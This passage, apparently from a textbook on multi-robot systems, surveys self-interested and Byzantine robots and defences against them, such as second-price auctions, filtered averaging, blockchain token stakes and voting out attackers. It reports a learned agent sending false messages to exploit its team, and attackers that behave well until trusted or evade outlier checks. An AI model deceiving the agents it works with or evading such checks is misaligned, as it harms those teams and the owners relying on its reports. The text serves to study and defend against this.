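A self-interested robot can also learn to exploit a team that has already learned to cooperate. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on a grid to maximise the sum of their rewards. Nearby agents exchanged lists of numbers, which the team had learned to use as messages. The researchers then replaced one agent with a learner that maximised only its own reward, while the others kept their old policies.

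In the coverage task, an agent earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. In the split version, only cells on one side of the grid counted. In path planning, agents earned rewards for standing on their own goals, and no two agents could occupy the same cell. The table gives average returns per agent.

| | Coverage, 6 agents | Split coverage, 6 agents | Path planning, 16 agents |
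|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agent, unable to send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Self-interested agent, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Each teammate, without its messages | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Each teammate, with its messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to translate messages back into what the sender had observed. The cooperative agents' messages were accurate, but the self-interested agent's messages misrepresented where it had been. It had learned to send false messages because the others then left more cells free for it, not because it was rewarded for harming the team. When the agents were physically separated and didn't compete for the same cells, its messages made no difference.

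The harm to the collective varied more across tasks than the harm to the teammates would suggest. In the coverage task, the six agents' total return was 339 without the false messages and 332 with them. In the split version, it was 265 in both cases. In both versions, the messages mostly transferred reward from the team to one agent, so an owner interested only in the total area covered would hardly notice them. In path planning, the total for all 16 agents fell from 438 to 171, presumably because misled agents got in each other's way.

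When the cooperative agents resumed training, they recovered most of what they had lost, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without sending messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not let both sides keep adapting, a case they left for later work, so their result doesn't show which side would win in the long run. In the evolutionary experiments, where senders and receivers evolved together, neither side won outright.

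A team that is already at work may have no time to retrain. For this situation, *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence in which an agent checks its neighbours' messages against what it has seen them do. If a neighbour reports that it has covered the north side but has been moving around in the south, the agent has a reason to distrust the report. The defence works only if the agent can see the neighbour, but messages are most useful when robots can't see one another.

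Shah and Marden proved that a player can sometimes gain by abandoning the group's learning rule. Their players couldn't exchange messages, so the proof doesn't show how well a team could protect itself by checking messages.

### A better offer from outside

A robot may join a team willingly and then receive a more valuable offer. In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) use "intention reconciliation" for the choice between keeping a commitment and dropping it for a conflicting option. They simulated 60 software agents working together for 52 weeks. Team tasks paid between 5 and 100, while outside offers paid between 100 and 195. When an agent defaulted on a task, another agent took over if one was free. Each default imposed a cost on the team, which was higher if no agent was free. All 60 agents shared that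 cost equally, so a defaulter kept the whole gain and paid only a sixtieth of the cost.

Grosz and colleagues tried two penalties based on an agent's record. Under the ranking policy, agents with better records got the more valuable tasks. Defaulting on a task lowered an agent's score by 1 if a colleague stepped in and by 5 if nobody could, and the score moved halfway back to zero each week. An agent with two covered defaults and one uncovered default would start at −7 and reach −3.5 a week later if it didn't default again. Under the discount policy, the scheduler assigned tasks at random but cut the pay for some of them, mainly according to the agent's own record.

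A penalty deters an agent only if the agent cares about future income. In the simulations, an agent multiplied its expected weekly loss by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight it gave each week relative to the week before. Suppose an offer pays 95 more than the task, and defaulting would reduce next week's income by 100. An agent with a δ of 0.4 values the future loss at 67 and defaults, while one with a δ of 0.85 values it at 567 and stays.

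Agents could also weigh their reputation separately from pay. Each kept a private tally of "brownie points", which rose when it turned down an offer and fell when it defaulted. Under the ranking policy, average individual income was highest when the tally counted for 10% of each decision. Agents that gave it less weight defaulted so often that the shared costs exceeded their gains, while those that gave it more turned down too many good offers. Under the discount policy, the best weight was zero, perhaps because agents could predict their losses more accurately.

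Agents generally defaulted less under the discount policy than under the ranking policy, which raised the group's income from its own tasks. Their individual incomes tended to be lower, partly because the simulation discarded the pay it deducted. Fewer defaults also left more agents available as substitutes. When there were three outside offers for every four tasks, no substitute was available for 6% of the offers under the discount policy, compared with 48% under the ranking policy.

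Both policies left room for free-riding. Under the ranking policy, agents without brownie points earned slightly more than agents with them in mixed groups, although a group with no brownie points earned less than a group in which every agent had them. Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers would have little incentive to build less responsible agents, because the advantage was so small. The incentive could be larger for a firm with a thousand robots, since small gains per robot add up. The study also used software agents that could all do every task, whereas a default by the only robot able to lift a heavy load might be more profitable and more harmful.

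According to Grosz and colleagues, making the defaulter pay the whole cost would practically stop defaults and raise the group's income. But it would considerably reduce individual incomes, and some defaults are worth allowing. Their example is an agent that abandons a routine backup to help restore a crashed computer system. They also cite work by Teague and Sonenberg in which penalties for defaulting discouraged agents from making commitments.

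### Changing the reward or paying for the truth

The remedies available to the person responsible for a collective depend on what that person controls. Someone who controls all the software can give every robot an aligned reward, such as the difference reward, assuming that no owner will change it back. The operator of a building shared by several firms doesn't control their robots' software, but can pay the firms.

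Suppose the operator wants a pallet moved, and robots from firms A, B and C could do it at a cost of 40, 55 and 70 cents. Only each firm knows its own cost. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, firm A should bid just under 55. If it overestimates B's cost and bids 60, B wins and the job costs 15 cents more than necessary.

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed a remedy, the second-price auction. When the auction is used to buy a service, the lowest bidder wins but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. The table shows what happens if B and C bid their true costs.

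| Firm A's bid | Winner | Payment to the winner | Firm A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | 55 | 15 |
| 40, its true cost | A | 55 | 15 |
| 50 | A | 55 | 15 |
| 60 | B | 60 | 0 |

Firm A can't gain by lying, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives if it does. Firm B can't gain by lying either. If it bid 35 cents to take the job from firm A, it would receive 40 cents for work that costs it 55. Firm A's profit of 15 cents equals the amount it saves, since without it the job would cost 55 cents instead of 40. The auction therefore gives firm A its difference reward as profit, without anyone changing its robot's software.

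The operator pays 55 cents for work that costs 40, and the auction produces honest bids only if the firms know their costs and bid independently. If B agreed to bid 70, A would receive 70 and could share the extra 15 cents with B. Separate auctions can also fail to produce honest bids when a robot's cost for one job depends on whether it wins another, as with two adjacent shelves. An honest bid also doesn't ensure that the winner will do the work. The winner may default if a better offer arrives after the auction, so the operator needs a penalty for defaulting.

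### Rules for everyone

A social law, such as "robots without a load wait at the door", restricts what robots may do so that they don't interfere with one another. Grosz and colleagues distinguish such laws from their own penalties, which let an agent break a commitment but change what it gains by doing so. They note that a social law has to fit a particular kind of work, whereas a penalty for broken commitments can apply to many kinds.

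A law works without enforcement if it selects an equilibrium, such as keeping right in a corridor. The rule about waiting at the door needs enforcement, because a robot that ignores it gets through sooner. Somebody has to identify offenders and fine them or shut them out of the building. The lawmaker also has to anticipate the situations the robots will meet. Without an exception for emergencies, an empty robot on its way to put out a fire would have to wait at the door too.

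### Letting the group split

All these remedies are meant to make robots act together despite their different interests, but the robots can also be allowed to separate. A consensus cost is what a member gives up by going along with the group's choice. It hardly matters in a vote on facts, but it can be high for the minority when robots have different goals.

*Consensus costs and conflict in robot swarms* (2014) simulated a moving group whose members had different destinations, using a model based on animal groups. Each member could stay for the protection of the group or leave for the place it preferred. Allowing this conflict significantly improved the members' success in reaching their different goals, and the group still held together much of the time. That would be good enough for delivery robots that travel together for convenience, but not for robots carrying a beam, which would sometimes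 separate and drop it.

Whether splitting up is worthwhile depends on what the robots gain by staying together, and the robots that want to leave may not account for all of it. Suppose three robots have work in the north and two in the south. Each earns 10 at its own destination and 2 at the other. Each also gains an extra amount if all five travel together, perhaps because they share a radio relay, but loses it if they split up.

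| Extra gain per robot from staying together | Total if all go north | Total if they split | What the two southern robots prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 50 | Leaving |
| 5 | 59 | 50 | Leaving |
| 9 | 79 | 50 | Staying |

If staying together is worth 2 points to each robot, forcing a consensus wastes 6 points, and the operator should let the group split. If it is worth 9, the southern robots choose to stay. The conflict matters when the value is between 3.2 and 8. At a value of 5, each southern robot gains 3 by leaving, but each of the three northern robots loses 5. The northern robots' owners could pay the southern ones 4 per robot to stay, and everyone would be better off than after a split. If payments are impossible, the operator has to choose between a rule against leaving, which somebody must enforce, and a split that loses 9 points in total.

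## Whether a robot can be trusted

Paying robots to stay with a group is worthwhile only if they then do useful work, so the owner who pays has to decide whether to trust them. Trust in a robot is a warranted expectation that it will act for the collective objective, where "warranted" means based on evidence rather than a run of good luck.

A robot can deserve trust in one respect and not in another. Competence is the ability to do the job, fidelity is doing what the specification says, and honesty is sending reports that match what the robot has sensed and done. A delivery robot that accurately reports the charge of its weak battery is honest but not competent to make a long trip. The foragers that learned to wander were faithful to their reward, but that reward served the swarm badly. A robot from another firm may be competent and faithful to its owner, yet send false reports when that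 benefits it, as the self-interested agent in the coverage task did.

A robot that receives a wrong report often can't tell what caused the error, because different faults can produce the same report. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) consider robots that estimate what share of a floor is white. One of them might keep reporting 0% because its wheels are spinning on a black tile, a loose screw has left its sensor at the wrong height, its software has crashed, or an intruder controls it.

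### Grounds for trust and what they miss

An engineer can test a robot and check its software before deployment, before it can do harm. But the test can't cover later wear, tampering or updates, or conditions that nobody thought to include. Passing also shows only that the robot matches its specification, which may be wrong. Robots may join or leave an open swarm while it is working, so some may never have been tested. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that such swarms have no built-in way to vet robots before admitting them.

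Robots can also check one another's reports and behaviour against their own sensor readings. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) describes a related check for robots that spread out to watch an area. Each robot broadcasts its position and moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. Because the robots make room for one another, one that heads for a particular spot instead drives the others away and may end up as the only robot watching it.

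Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network on simulations of normal robots to estimate how likely a movement is, given a robot's surroundings. They classified robots that moved in unlikely ways as antagonists. The best version caught at least 80% of each of five types of antagonist, including some that disguised their approach, and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. Tests on real robots gave similar results.

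These rates are less reassuring when antagonists are rare. Suppose 2 robots in a fleet of 100 are antagonists and the method wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would flag about four normal robots and one or two antagonists, so a flag would justify inspecting a robot but not excluding it. The check also depends on the positions robots broadcast, and a robot that is out of sight can misreport where it is.

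A record of past conduct covers more than any single check, but the robot may have had little to gain by misbehaving in the situations recorded. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes robots that jointly train a model and earn tokens for useful contributions. Some of the simulated attackers contributed good work at first and later used their tokens to manipulate the model. When there were three or more of these attackers, they consistently earned more tokens than the honest robots. A newcomer has no record, and a robot with a bad one may return under a new name. One attacker may also pose as many robots, which engineers call a Sybil attack.

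The power to exclude a robot limits the harm from trusting it wrongly, and gives an owner who profits from the group a reason to make its robots follow the rules. But this power isn't evidence about whether a particular robot can be trusted. It can't deter a broken robot, and it may end only the influence that a robot has through messages. For example, a robot stuck in the nest doorway still blocks it after the other robots start ignoring its messages.

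### Agreement when some robots may lie

Large numbers can make up for a few bad robots only when their failures don't influence other robots, according to *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (2023). Swarm engineers had long assumed this without that limit. If one of twenty foragers stops, the other nineteen can carry on, but a Byzantine robot that sends wrong messages may change what all nineteen do.

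The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. If the messages are unsigned, no method works unless fewer than a third of the generals are traitors.

In a group of three robots, one faulty robot can prevent the other two from agreeing. Suppose robot A tells robots B and C whether to enter a corridor or wait. B hears "enter" from A, but C reports that A said "wait". Either C is faulty and has misreported the order, or A is faulty and gave two different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases. It has to enter, because C may be the faulty one, and sound robots are supposed to obey a sound leader. By the same reasoning, C has to wait whenever A tells it to. If A is the faulty robot, B therefore enters while C waits, even though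 both are sound.

Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If D is faulty and A said "enter", B and C each have at least two "enter" versions. If A is faulty and says "enter" to two robots and "wait" to the third, all three have the same versions, so they all enter.

By this rule, 12 robots can tolerate three Byzantine members and 24 can tolerate seven. Lamport and colleagues prove that the limit is the same even if the robots only have to agree approximately, for example on a starting time to within ten minutes. With their method, sending a single order among 24 robots with up to seven faults would take about 21 billion messages, though later methods need far fewer.

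The method assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a robot can detect when a message is missing. Its basic form also requires that every robot can reach every other robot directly. A swarm like that of Strobel and colleagues, whose robots communicate over about 10 centimetres, doesn't meet these conditions.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit. If B and C show each other A's signed orders and the orders differ, they know that A is faulty. Lamport and colleagues show that, with signatures, the sound robots can agree no matter how many others are faulty. But they agree only on what A said, so if a broken sensor makes A send everyone the same wrong reading, they will all use it.

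### Averaging without the extremes

Robots that need to agree on a number can limit the influence of bad reports by using filtered averaging, which engineers call W-MSR. Each robot ignores the most extreme reports and averages the rest with its own value. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the robot doesn't need to know the whole network or identify the bad robots. It does need a value for F, the largest number of bad neighbours it has to tolerate.

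Each robot compares its neighbours' reported values with its own. It drops the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own, and the robots repeat this until their values settle. For example, suppose that F is 1, a robot's own value is 25, and its neighbours report 0, 24, 26 and 27. The robot drops 0 and 27, then averages 24, 25 and 26 to get 25. Averaging all five values would have given 20.4.

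The robot in the example dropped 27 although nothing was wrong with that report. In a suitable network, the method guarantees a final value between the sound robots' lowest and highest starting values, but that value may not be their average. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient method can guarantee the average.

Filtering can prevent agreement even when every robot works properly. Suppose ten robots form two groups of five, and each robot hears the other four in its group and one robot from the other group. One group starts at 20 and the other at 30. With F = 1, every robot drops the only report it gets from the other group, so both groups keep their starting values. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a similar example to show that a network can have many connections and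 still fail to reach agreement.

A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot that hears at least *r* robots outside its group. Filtered averaging works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no sound robot has more than F bad neighbours. With F = 1, the network has to be 3-robust. Five robots that all hear one another meet this condition, but the two groups of five don't, because each robot hears only one robot outside its group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some 2F-robust networks fail, so the general requirement can't be lowered to 2F.

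A weaker condition is enough if the whole network contains at most F bad robots and each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every robot in one of the groups must hear from at least F + 1 robots outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must each hear from at least F + 1 robots outside their own group. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

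Moving robots keep making and breaking links, so a network that meets the condition now may not meet it a minute later. Checking the condition is also hard, as *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) points out, because the number of pairs of groups grows so fast. With 24 robots, there are about 141 billion. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that a sparser network can be enough if robots relay messages for one another, although relayed values may arrive late. The designer also has to guess F. A guess that is too low lets bad values through, while one that is too high makes the robots discard more good reports and need a denser network.

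### Making false reports expensive

A filter discards a bad report, but the sender can keep sending more. Strobel and colleagues made robots pay for each report, so that a robot whose reports the swarm kept rejecting would eventually run out of money.

In the experiments, up to 24 real robots drove around at random on a floor with 25% white tiles and had to agree on that percentage. Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared log of signed messages in which nobody can change an old entry without invalidating the later ones. A program stored in the log, called a smart contract, collected the robots' estimates and managed their tokens.

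Sending an estimate cost 40 tokens. When the contract had collected as many estimates as there were robots, it rejected those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates were accepted got their 40 tokens back and split the tokens the others had lost. If the contract rejected 3 of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots split 120 tokens, gaining about 9.2 each. Every robot also received occasional grants of 20 tokens, but these became rarer over time, so a robot had to send acceptable estimates to keep taking part.

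With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots were Byzantine and always reported 0%, it stayed below 2.2 points, although the swarm took longer to settle. A plain average would be off by 9.4 points if the other 15 robots reported exactly 25%. With unsigned messages, 24 robots could tolerate at most seven Byzantine ones. The blockchain's signatures help the swarm tolerate more, but the system still fails if more than half the robots are Byzantine. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation.

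Their article gives the cut-off for rejecting an estimate as 20 percentage points, while Zakir and colleagues, who built on the system, give it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. With nine robots reporting zero, the first average would be about 15.6%. A 20-point cut-off would accept the zeros, whereas a 10-point cut-off would reject them and still accept an estimate of 25%.

The contract checks later estimates against the swarm's earlier ones, so early errors can be hard to correct. When Zakir and colleagues simulated the system with eight robots, half of them Byzantine, the estimate moved towards zero. Honest newcomers couldn't reverse this, because by then their correct estimates were the outliers. Honest robots can also lose money by being wrong early. In one simulation by Strobel and colleagues, two honest robots earned much less than the others because they had sent estimates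 after only a few sensor readings.

The log needs far more memory than the simplest swarm robots have. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, it grew to 73.6 megabytes, which fits easily on a 16-gigabyte memory card but not in a few kilobytes of memory. New entries also came at least 15 seconds apart, which is too slow for deciding which robot goes first at a doorway.

### Voting robots out of an open swarm

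The token economy had a fixed membership, but a swarm may need to grow. In one simulation by Zakir and colleagues, 12 robots struggled to estimate how much of a large floor was white, but adding honest robots until there were 30 brought the error close to zero. Opening the swarm also lets Byzantine robots in, so the researchers let members vote one another out. They call this arrangement a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules for membership and voting are written into a smart contract.

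About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates. If at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, call for a vote, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The contract removes any robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. The others then ignore its messages. The original members can vote from the start, but a newcomer must first send a set number of valid estimates, either 1 or 10 in the experiments.

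The simulations started with 12 robots on a floor where the white tiles lay in clusters. Each setting had ten one-hour runs. Some Byzantine robots always reported 0%, while subtler ones reported values close enough to the swarm's average to pass the older system's outlier test. Both kinds also tried to vote honest robots out.

| Start | Newcomers | Probation of 10 estimates | Probation of 1 estimate |
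|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 4 Byzantine | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine | Fewer honest robots removed | More honest robots removed |
| 12 honest | All Byzantine: two per removal, plus scheduled arrivals | Byzantine share peaked at 80% and ended below 33% | Share peaked at 100% and stayed high |
| 12 honest | Two per removal, plus scheduled arrivals, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine | Subtle Byzantine robots almost gone, swarm nearly twice its starting size | More Byzantine robots left |

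The longer probation led to smaller errors and fewer wrongful removals in all three experiments. In the first experiment, the subtler attackers made up about a third of the swarm under either probation, and the estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the truth. Under the short probation in the second experiment, newcomers could vote almost immediately and helped remove the original robots. Only the original robots could add entries to the log, so losing them could stall the log and prevent further removals.

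The swarm recovered from an 80% Byzantine share after Zakir and colleagues stopped admitting new Byzantine robots for the last 15 minutes, which they did to measure detection and removal alone. The result therefore shows that a swarm can recover once an influx has stopped, but not that it could keep the Byzantine share below a third while more kept arriving.

Probation delays an attacker's vote, but the attacker can still vote dishonestly afterwards. If 12 honest and 12 Byzantine robots can vote, either side can put any robot on half of the 24 lists, which is enough to remove it. Low turnout makes wrongful removals easier, because five votes are enough if only ten robots submit lists in time.

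The detection rule also put honest robots at risk because it treated close agreement among three or more robots as a sign of collusion. Honest robots also agree more closely as the swarm approaches the right answer, and Zakir and colleagues say this contributed to the high number of wrongful removals in the third experiment. If no group appeared suspicious, the rule tested for outliers instead, with a cut-off that widened when the estimates varied more.

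The design allows each robot to keep its detection method private, so that attackers can't learn how to avoid it. But in the experiments, all the honest robots used the same method, and the subtler attackers were built to evade the older system rather than this one. Zakir and colleagues suggest that looking at a robot's full history would help against robots that behave well until they gain trust, but the version they tested considered only recent estimates.

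The tests with real robots covered only the second experiment, with one run for each combination of attacker and probation. Each began with eight robots on one square metre of floor, and no more were added once 24 were active. The swarm shrank much as it did in matching simulations. This shows that the procedure can run on real robots, but one run per setting is too few to show how often it would fail.

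### Voting under the rules and voting on the rules

The robots in these experiments could decide who stayed in the swarm, but they couldn't change the length of the probation, the voting period or the number of votes needed for a removal. Zakir and colleagues call decisions under fixed rules like these operational governance. They didn't test constitutional governance, which covers decisions about the rules themselves.

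They suggest that rule changes require more than a simple majority and take effect only after a delay, so that robots or a human supervisor can stop a harmful one. They also describe an arrangement in which people set the rules and robots vote within them.

The second experiment is a good argument for not letting the robots change the probation rule. When four out of five members were Byzantine, the swarm could still recover because most of the newcomers had no vote. If the original robots had earlier voted to shorten the probation to one estimate, perhaps so that honest newcomers could help sooner, the swarm would have been in the same position as the swarms that the Byzantine robots took over. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't have prevented this, since the honest robots might all have supported the change.

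But fixed rules can be wrong too. The rule that only original members could add to the log left some swarms unable to recover once those members were gone. Somebody outside the swarm needs the power to correct such a rule, and the robots must be able to tell that person from an intruder.

### An honest robot in an unusual place

All these defences treat disagreement as suspicious, even when a robot disagrees because it has observed something the others haven't. Suppose five honest robots each examine a different fifth of a floor and find that their sections are 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 90% white. The whole floor is then 25% white, the average of the five figures.

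If all five can hear one another and use filtered averaging with F = 1, the other four drop the 90% report every time. After one round, the robot that started at 90 has moved to 30, the one that started at 5 is at 8.75, and the other three are at 10. All five eventually agree on 10%. The network is robust enough for the theory's guarantee to hold, and the result does lie between the lowest and highest starting values. But it is less than half the true figure, because the filter discarded the only report about the white area.

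Under the token economy, this robot could lose its stake, and in an open swarm the others might vote it out. Zakir and colleagues found that the final estimates of 12 honest robots varied widely when the tiles were clustered, and warn that this variation makes wrongful accusations more likely. Waiting until each robot has covered more of the floor would help, because their estimates would be closer together by then.

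If there isn't time for that, the swarm can send a second robot to the same place. If the second robot also finds 90%, the first was probably right and the swarm should keep its report. This check requires robots to report where they took their readings, which many simple ones can't do. Wenger and colleagues' method similarly considers a robot's surroundings when judging each movement. A movement that would be odd in the middle of the area may be normal near a wall.

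### A fault that every robot shares

Comparing robots with one another can't detect a mistake that they all make. Suppose a software update makes every robot in a swarm overestimate the white share by 10 points. Their reports still agree, so a filter has nothing to remove and no robot loses tokens for the error. If one robot missed the update, its correct report would be the outlier and the others might vote it out. The one-third limit doesn't help either, because every updated robot is faulty.

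Robots can sometimes correct a shared fault if the kind of fault is known in advance. *BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025) studies swarms in which every robot's floor sensor gradually gets worse. Each robot estimates its own sensor's accuracy and adjusts the readings, so the swarm doesn't have to exclude any robots.

If a share *f* of the tiles is black and the sensor is right with probability *b*, the robot will see black in a share

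*bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

of its readings. Suppose that 75% of the tiles are black. A sensor that is right 90% of the time will report black 70% of the time, and one that has declined to 70% accuracy will report it 60% of the time. A robot that knows about the decline can work back from 60% to the true 75%. If it still assumes 90% accuracy, it will arrive at 62.5%.

The robot has to estimate both the floor and its own accuracy from the same readings, which is difficult because a result of 60% could also come from a perfect sensor on a floor that is 60% black. To separate the two, Chin and Pinciroli combine neighbours' estimates with a starting value for the accuracy and a model of how it declines. In simulations and on real robots, the swarm's estimates were about as good as if the robots had known their true accuracy, especially when the starting value and the model were right. The method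 did worse when black and white tiles were almost equally common. On a floor that is exactly half black, a sensor reports black half the time whatever its accuracy, so the readings contain no information about how far the accuracy has declined.

This solution doesn't work for most software faults, because nobody can specify in advance how an unknown bug will distort a robot's reports. Robots that all use the same language model may also share its mistakes. If the model misreads "clear the doorway" as an order to remove the door, ten copies voting on the meaning may all choose that reading. Using different models would help to the extent that they make different errors, which an operator would have to test. If an intruder compromised a language model that a whole fleet relied on, the robots could all act against their owner without disagreeing with one another.

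To detect a shared fault, the operator needs a check that doesn't depend on the robots' agreement. The operator can, for example, drive them over a patch of floor whose white share a person has already measured. If they all report 35% on a patch that is 25% white, the fault is obvious. This test only covers what somebody thought to measure, and the operator has to repeat it after every update.
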